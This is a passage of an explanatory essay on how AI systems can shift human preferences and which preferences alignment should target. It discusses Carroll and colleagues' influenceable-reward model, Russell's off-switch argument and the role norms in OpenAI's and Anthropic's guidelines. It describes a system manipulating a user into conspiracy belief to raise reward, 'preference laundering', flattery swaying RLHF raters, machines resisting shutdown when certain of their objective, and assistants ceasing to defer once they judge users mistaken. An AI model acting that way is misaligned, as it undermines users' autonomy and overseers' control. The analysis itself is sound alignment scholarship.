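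A shift that fades within one task looks more like a preference constructed on the spot than a lasting change in values. It could still affect training, because a developer who asked for ratings straight after a conversation would be measuring values that the conversation had just shifted. The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats did not change them.

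Personalised models can tailor what they say to each user, which might make them more likely to influence people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves its users' wishes towards its own commercial or political ends while appearing to serve them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model every day for five days. Personalisation changed how they sought advice and shared information, but changes in how close they felt to the model and how useful they found it came mainly from repeated use. The study measured attitudes to AI and advice, so it is only indirect evidence about values, but it suggests that a system needn't know much about people to affect them.

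### Judging by earlier, current or later preferences

If an AI system can change what someone wants, its designer has to decide which of the person's preferences it should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. Instead of a fixed reward function, they use one that depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action, a, can change both θ and the state of the world, s:

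(s, θ) and action a → (s′, θ′)

reward = R_θ(s, a, s′)

The same event can now get a different score depending on which θ we use to judge it.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and would score the first at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original self, who scores a day without conspiracy theories at 0. Suppose the system runs for five days.

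| Whose judgement counts | Five days of conspiracy theories | Five days of nothing | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −500 | 0 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is each day | −100 + 4 × 100 = +300 | 0 | Converts Bob |
| Bob as he ends up | +500 | 0 | Converts Bob |

Nobody programmed the system to manipulate Bob. If the system counts his current preferences, converting him causes an initial loss but produces a net gain from the third day. If it counts only his final preferences, the gain is immediate because the sum excludes his original objection.

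Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time relies on the user's preferences at each moment. They liken ordinary RLHF to using final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or concealment in the answer may already have swayed them. They acknowledge that these comparisons are simplified. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, concludes that economists can no longer treat choices as independent evidence of welfare when a system helps to create the wants it satisfies.

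Acting on initial preferences looks safest in Bob's case, but only because the example starts before his conversion. If the system had learned his preferences a week later, it would keep him a conspiracy theorist and convert him back if he ever lost interest. Acting on initial preferences can also lead a system to change someone. Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that acted on his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

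Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that looked only two days ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob under his current preferences. But a system that plans one step ahead has an incentive to show clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust the platform less later. A system that planned further ahead would take that loss of trust into account.

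Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would judge it at least as good as doing nothing. Of the allowed policies, it then discards any that some versions judge worse than another allowed policy and none judge better. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

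We might object that Bob's example is loaded, since almost everyone thinks conspiracy theories are bad for him. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point, noting that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. The same numbers in the table could describe piano lessons, which a child may hate at first and later love, and many parents would then accept the −100.

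Stigler and Becker might reply that the child has acquired musical skill and Bob has acquired beliefs about what conspiracy theories tell him, while the tastes of both have stayed the same. We could then write a single fixed reward function that takes skills and beliefs as inputs. Carroll and colleagues consider a version of this approach and argue that we would still have to decide how much the converted Bob's satisfaction should count in that function.

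### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose rules for how they may do so. Under their proposal, which they call Constructive Alignment, a system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- Coherence: the system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
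- Endorsement: the person should not regret the overall course of events when looking back at the end.
- Bounded influence: preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors behind the person's preferences should not grow.
- Empowerment: when the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

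Each constraint can rule out changes that the others allow. Endorsement alone would permit Bob's conversion, because he is glad of it afterwards. Epistemic integrity would forbid it if the theories are false. But a system can change someone's values without telling them anything untrue, as the models in Rahman and colleagues' experiment may have done when they drew people's attention to personal interests. Only a limit on influence would then prevent the change.

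That limit has its own problem, because it measures how far preferences move and ignores the direction. Suppose that, without an assistant, the smoker's desire for cigarettes would stay at 7 out of 10. An assistant that lowers it to 6, 5 and 4 over three weeks produces gaps of 1, 2 and 3, which total 6. One that raises it to 8, 9 and 10 produces the same gaps. A limit of 5 on the total would forbid both. Kanwal and Tran also cap the gap at each moment and describe this as a limit on the speed of change. But as written, the cap limits only the distance from the baseline, so a sudden jump of 3 satisfies it whenever a gradual drift to 3 does.

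Kanwal and Tran recognise the difficulty that addiction poses. They say that a baseline of no intervention helps to limit manipulation but is inadequate where a person's existing path is harmful, and that intervening may then protect the person's agency. Someone has to decide which paths are harmful. Kanwal and Tran concede that even when the model includes preference change, the aim remains unsettled until we say which changes count as improvements. The five constraints, the baseline and the allowances all express such judgements, and they present theirs as one possible set.

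In their defence, a designer who trains a system on clicks makes the same judgements, but less carefully. Writing the judgements down lets other people dispute them. They would still be hard to apply, because a system would have to estimate how someone's preferences would have developed without it. Kanwal and Tran would reserve the strictest requirements for systems with the most influence.

One could let the person concerned decide. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. She first tries to govern her own preferences and then tries to take that power back. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help friends through such changes without a theory of whether the earlier or later self has authority, and they hope that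 assistants can learn to make similarly acceptable compromises. A friend would probably ask Alice what had changed since her first request, and would take her answer more seriously if the friend had not talked her into changing her mind.

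## Should AI systems aim at preferences at all?

A friend could help Alice without first working out which of her preferences to maximise. A designer who wants an AI assistant to behave as well as that friend could still have it aim at Alice's preferences, but keep it uncertain about what they are. The designer could instead have it aim at the preferences Alice would have on reflection, or model the values behind her preferences. More radically, the designer could have the assistant follow standards for what a good assistant does, and use Alice's preferences only as information.

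The smoker is a good test case for these approaches. Suppose they told their assistant last week that they had quit smoking, and tonight they ask it to order a packet of cigarettes. They know what smoking does to people, and nobody has misled or pressured them.

### Staying uncertain about what people want

Stuart Russell, who helped to introduce inverse reinforcement learning, set out the best-known version of the uncertainty approach in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. If it is unsure what people want, it can instead treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is doing something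 they don't want.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues turned this argument into a small mathematical model. Let u be how much better off the person would be, by their own preferences, if the machine acted than if it did nothing. Deciding alone, the machine can expect at best the larger of the average of u and 0. If it lets a person who knows u decide, it acts only when u is positive, and

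average of max(u, 0) ≥ max(average of u, 0)

Suppose the assistant estimates that the smoker would really rather smoke on 60% of evenings (u = 2) and would really rather not on the other 40% (u = −4). Ordering a packet every evening is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 on average, and never ordering is worth 0. Doing whatever the smoker asks is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because the packet arrives only when the smoker prefers it. An assistant that satisfies preferences therefore has a reason to leave the decision to the smoker.

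This assumes that the smoker asks for cigarettes only when they really prefer them. If craving also makes them ask on a fraction q of the evenings when they would rather stay off, doing what they ask is worth 1.2 − 1.6q. Once q is above 0.75, the assistant does better to refuse every time. A system that defers because people choose well will stop deferring if it models them as choosing badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this worse, because behaviour alone can't show which requests are mistakes, so the assistant's estimate of q depends on the designer's assumptions. The incentive to defer also disappears as the assistant becomes sure of u, because it then has nothing to gain by asking.

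A designer could require the assistant to defer no matter how confident it becomes. That may well be wise, but the requirement would be a rule about how assistants should behave and would no longer follow from the aim of satisfying preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as a general target but accept them for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or check their maths homework, they usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. A reward function can represent those trade-offs reasonably well, and a system limited to such a task can't cause much trouble by maximising it. But the smoker's request is also a grocery order, so even a narrow task can involve difficult trade-offs.

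### What would the smoker want on reflection?

If the smoker's request tonight might be a mistake, the assistant could aim at what the smoker would want after learning the facts and thinking it over. This works well when someone's preferences change because they learn something. For example, if Tony would choose Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed, an assistant that knows it is open should tell him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could go further and infer what people would come to want if they thought harder about what they value. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition.

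People sometimes change what they want by drifting, by deciding to live differently, or by adapting to an addictive or oppressive environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that in these cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. A smoker who resolved last week to quit and asks for a cigarette tonight knew as much about cigarettes then as now, so more information won't settle which preference to act on.

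Stuart Armstrong has sketched a way to settle such conflicts using the person's own judgements. It has four steps:

1. Collect the person's basic preferences, meaning the judgements they make in their own thinking, such as that one outcome is better than another or that something they did was foolish. Count only judgements they make, or would make, in reasonable situations. This leaves out anything they could be brought to say by drugs, brain surgery or manipulation.
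2. Collect their preferences about their preferences, such as a wish not to want cigarettes.
3. Weight all of these by how strongly the person holds them, and combine them into one utility function. Preferences about preferences can strengthen, weaken or cancel the others.
4. If some preferences about preferences are strong enough, let them change the method of combination as well.

The scheme has an advantage over preference purification, in which an economist decides which choices were errors, because it relies on the person's own attitudes. The smoker's regret and their wish to be rid of the craving both count against smoking. If they also resent being bound by old promises, that counts too.

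The result depends heavily on how we combine these judgements. Armstrong would add up most preferences, so that a large gain on one can make up for a loss on another. For preferences about what kind of person to be, he suggests a smoothed version of the minimum, which gives the most weight to the least satisfied preference. The table uses made-up scores and, for simplicity, an ordinary minimum.

| What the assistant does | Enjoyment this evening | Being someone who keeps resolutions | Sum | Minimum |
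|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the packet | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Doesn't order it | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Taking the sum favours ordering, while taking the minimum favours not ordering. Armstrong would let the smoker's own views decide which method applies to which preference, but those views may also conflict.

The order of the corrections can matter just as much, even when the person's judgements stay the same. Suppose the smoker accepts one rule to ignore any wish that comes from craving and another to ignore any wish that comes from guilt. Guilt produced the resolution and the rule against craving, while craving produced the desire for a cigarette and the rule against guilt. Applying the rule against craving first removes the desire and the rule against guilt, leaving the resolution. Applying the rule against guilt first removes the resolution and the rule against craving, leaving the desire.

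Armstrong acknowledges that some of his choices are arbitrary. He is aiming for an adequate outcome, not the best one, and hopes that different starting points will lead to different but acceptable results. One reason is that the long-term future may have enough resources to mostly satisfy almost every preference. But those resources don't help with present choices, such as whether the smoker gets a packet of cigarettes tonight. Some people also hold harsh or ignorant views about what they ought to want. Armstrong would give such views less weight, but the designer would then be correcting the person after all.

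### Modelling what lies behind a preference

Sotala criticised utility functions for leaving out the reasons behind preferences, and proposes a definition of values based on reinforcement learning. Sotala suggests that the brain stores the value of a situation, meaning the reward it expects from that point on, as feelings attached to concepts. A person's values are then concepts that cover previously rewarding situations and that the person has come to care about for their own sake.

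Feelings seem to spread in roughly the way this predicts. Someone who is afraid of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then become anxious about zoos, and eventually about any occasion when somebody might suggest going to one. A learning program passes value back from one situation to those that lead to it in much the same way. Sotala also cites a study in which high-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. These findings show that feelings go along with behaviour, but they don't establish that the feelings are what people value.

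To apply the definition, the assistant would need to know how the smoker feels about cigarettes, health and being a non-smoker. Sotala tentatively conjectures that liking should take priority over wanting, which would favour the resolution if the smoker craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them. But pleasant associations can come from poor sources, such as the decades tobacco advertisers spent creating them. Feelings also depend on the state of the body. Rats normally dislike very salty food, but come to want and like it when they are short of salt. The smoker's feelings may similarly favour the resolution in the morning and smoking at night.

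People never get the chance to show most of what they care about, as de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out. We can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, although few of us have met the cousin or watched them deal with scorpions. We infer it from other things that nearly everyone values, such as staying healthy. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI system could do the same, using the formula

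V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

Here V(o) is how much the person values outcome o, and r(o) is how much they value it for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of x, given the person's beliefs.

The main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose she scores having flu at −100 and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine then raises her expected score from −10 to −4, an impact of 6. If the injection itself is worth −1 to her, being vaccinated is worth 5. A program using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It could then keep booking injections for her after she became immune, when the formula would give each one a value of −1.

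This improves predictions of people's attitudes to new situations, including catastrophes that nobody has lived through, but it helps less with deciding what to do about smoking. Suppose a packet of cigarettes gives someone 3 units of enjoyment, a serious illness would take away 1,000, and they believe the packet adds 0.1 percentage points to their risk of that illness. The packet is then worth 3 − 1 = 2 to them. If it actually adds 0.5 points, a smoker who knew this would value the packet at 3 − 5 = −2. De Font-Reaulx raises almost exactly this case, in which a person smokes only because they underestimate the harm, and leaves open whether an AI system should help. Our smoker is harder still, because they have no false belief to correct.

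De Font-Reaulx's formula puts everything a person cares about on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people often have no such scale, and propose a model with three stages:

1. Evaluate: the person judges the options separately by each of the values that apply, such as health, pleasure or honesty.
2. Commensurate: the person weighs these judgements against each other in a way that depends on the context. This produces a ranking, but it may leave some options unranked.
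3. Decide: the person picks an action using whatever ranking they have.

The model could show that the smoker's first-stage judgements have not changed. Last week they judged that smoking was bad for their health and pleasant after dinner, and they judge the same tonight. But after a hard day, they weigh health against pleasure differently. An assistant that saw only the two rankings might instead conclude that the smoker had stopped caring about health.

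The extra detail makes the model harder to fit. One person may think smoking is very harmful but give health little weight, while another gives health great weight but thinks the harm is small, and both will ask for cigarettes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not carry enough information. They hope language models can supply some of it, since these models have learned from human writing how people use words such as "healthy" and "helpful". They also stress that the three stages describe how people choose, not what an AI system should do. An assistant could know that a smoker's weights have shifted since last week and still not know whether to act on the old weights or the new ones.

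### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system should instead aim to meet the standards that suit its role, as a good nurse or accountant does. They sketch what those standards might include for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and leaves the choice to them. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help harm someone.

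In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued for a broader moral standard, under which an AI system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) says Gabriel treats instructions, preferences, interests and values as distinct targets that serve different purposes. If a smoker tells an AI system to order a packet of cigarettes, that instruction conflicts with their interest in good health. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with much of Gabriel's argument, but find it unclear how anyone would put such an abstract standard into practice. The norms of a particular role are more limited and easier to specify.

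A system's role helps determine how it should respond to the smoker's request. A supermarket's ordering system should presumably sell them the cigarettes, just as a cashier would. A coaching app that the smoker joined to quit should bring up the resolution and offer an alternative. Neither system has to decide whether the resolution or the wish to break it reflects the real smoker. Li gives a similar example from hospitals. Nurses may train to care for the whole patient and speak up for them, while doctors may concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. A system trained on their pooled preferences could lose this difference between the two roles.

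On this view, developers already train models to follow norms, although they describe it as learning preferences. Raters who compare two answers for truthfulness or harmlessness are judging how well each meets a standard, not which one they would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would like a model that can produce copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but that wouldn't show that developers should build one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes the same view of raters, and adds that their standards stay fixed once developers collect the data, while users and the world keep changing.

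A general-purpose assistant faces more difficulty than a supermarket's system because its role is so open. Leaving the choice to the smoker favours ordering the packet, but putting their values ahead of an immediate request favours holding back, if we count the resolution as an expression of those values. Most of us would probably want the assistant to mention the resolution once, without lecturing, and then do as the smoker says. That seems a good answer, but we reach it through our own sense of how to treat an adult, and the list of standards doesn't rank the two considerations.

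### Do norms bring preferences back in?

A defender of preferences can reply that someone has to choose these norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate and agree on the norms for it. People will presumably agree to norms that they prefer to the alternatives. Whether assistants should mention a broken resolution once, every time or never depends largely on what users want from an assistant, and we would have to ask them or watch what they choose to find out. Their answers may depend on how we put the question.

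Norms also need interpreting. An assistant can't respect the smoker's values without evidence of what they are, and that evidence is the same choices and statements as before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, but they see this as a separate task from learning how to help someone in light of those preferences.

The reply seems right about evidence, but it doesn't show that preferences should be the target. A doctor needs to know what her patients want, and follows professional rules that patients' wishes helped to shape, but few people would say she maximises the satisfaction of her patients' preferences. The distinction also affects what a machine does. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction scores higher if it converts him to conspiracy theories that he will enjoy afterwards. A norm against manipulation forbids this,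 no matter how satisfied he would end up.

Agreement on norms can also give different results from adding up preferences. In the copyright case, readers outnumber copyright holders, so a simple majority would allow the copying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that we might give copyright holders a veto. This could be justified because respect for persons requires it, or because everyone would prefer it on reflection, once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. The appeal to reflection relies again on idealised preferences, so it needs an account of how people would reflect. Appealing to respect avoids this, but means defending a moral principle that some of those affected may reject.

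Li warns that negotiating norms could deepen existing inequalities, because the quality of the result may depend on a society's capacity to organise democratic discussion. A community with little time or money for consultations could end up with assistants that follow other people's idea of good help. Collecting preferences from whoever happens to click or rate has a similar bias, though, and it is harder to notice.

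### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised document's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also has new guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under that guidance, a resolution the smoker mentioned last week would presumably be relevant to tonight's request.

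The passage most relevant to the smoker is in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026). OpenAI wants the model to consider both what a user wants immediately and how they might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such points and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat a prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have made. OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse".

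OpenAI's approach therefore uses idealised preferences only as a reason to start a conversation. If the model predicts that the smoker will regret buying the packet, it may say so, but it may not cancel the order on that basis.

In Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith likewise warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and ask the model to seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then fix it the user's way. They also criticise technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. To judge what is good for someone without imposing its own ideas, Claude can draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in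 another person's life. They write that people often see enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. Claude therefore has reason to say something to the smoker but to keep it short.

Both companies' guidelines come closest to the role-based view, since each describes how a good assistant treats people and neither makes satisfying preferences the whole aim. They also draw on the other approaches. Like Russell, both companies want their models to support human oversight, but they require this whether or not the model remains uncertain. Anthropic also uses a reflective standard, accepting only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Mowshowitz sees a difference in style, with OpenAI relying more on rules of action and Anthropic more on character.

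The guidelines describe what the companies want, which may differ from what the models do. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude won't always live up to the document. The training method can also blur the distinctions the guidelines draw, because, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. A rater who dislikes reminders and a rater who objects to paternalism on principle would both mark down an answer that mentions the resolution.

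Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have easy answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of them, because most emails can wait until morning and asking takes little effort. The smoker's request would be a harder case if he made it every night. By the tenth evening, another reminder would be nagging, but placing the order without comment might enable the kind of unhealthy pattern that Anthropic doesn't want its model to support.
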